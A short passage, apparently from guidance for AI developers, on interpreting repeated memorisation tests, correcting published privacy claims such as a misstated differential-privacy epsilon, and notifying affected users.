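A higher result doesn't always mean the risk has risen. Suppose the developer who published 40 copies in 10,000 passages repeats the test on a fresh sample. A result of 55 could easily be due to chance, but 70 could not. If the higher figure comes from a new kind of test, the old figure is still correct for the old test. The developer should publish both with their dates and put the new one first.

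The developer must correct the original statement if it was wrong, for instance because of a software error, a mistake in the proof or a claim that the test never supported. The developer should also correct a text, even if its numbers are accurate, when complaints or a comprehension test show that many readers misunderstand it. The developer should keep the old version available, with a note of what changed.

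People who made a decision because of the error need to hear about it directly. Suppose a company told users that a guess with a 1 in 100 chance could rise to at most 8 in 100, then discovers that the true ε was 6 instead of 2, which allows a chance of more than 99 in 100. The company should ask those users again before it trains another model on their chats, and tell them that it can't take their chats out of the model it has already released.
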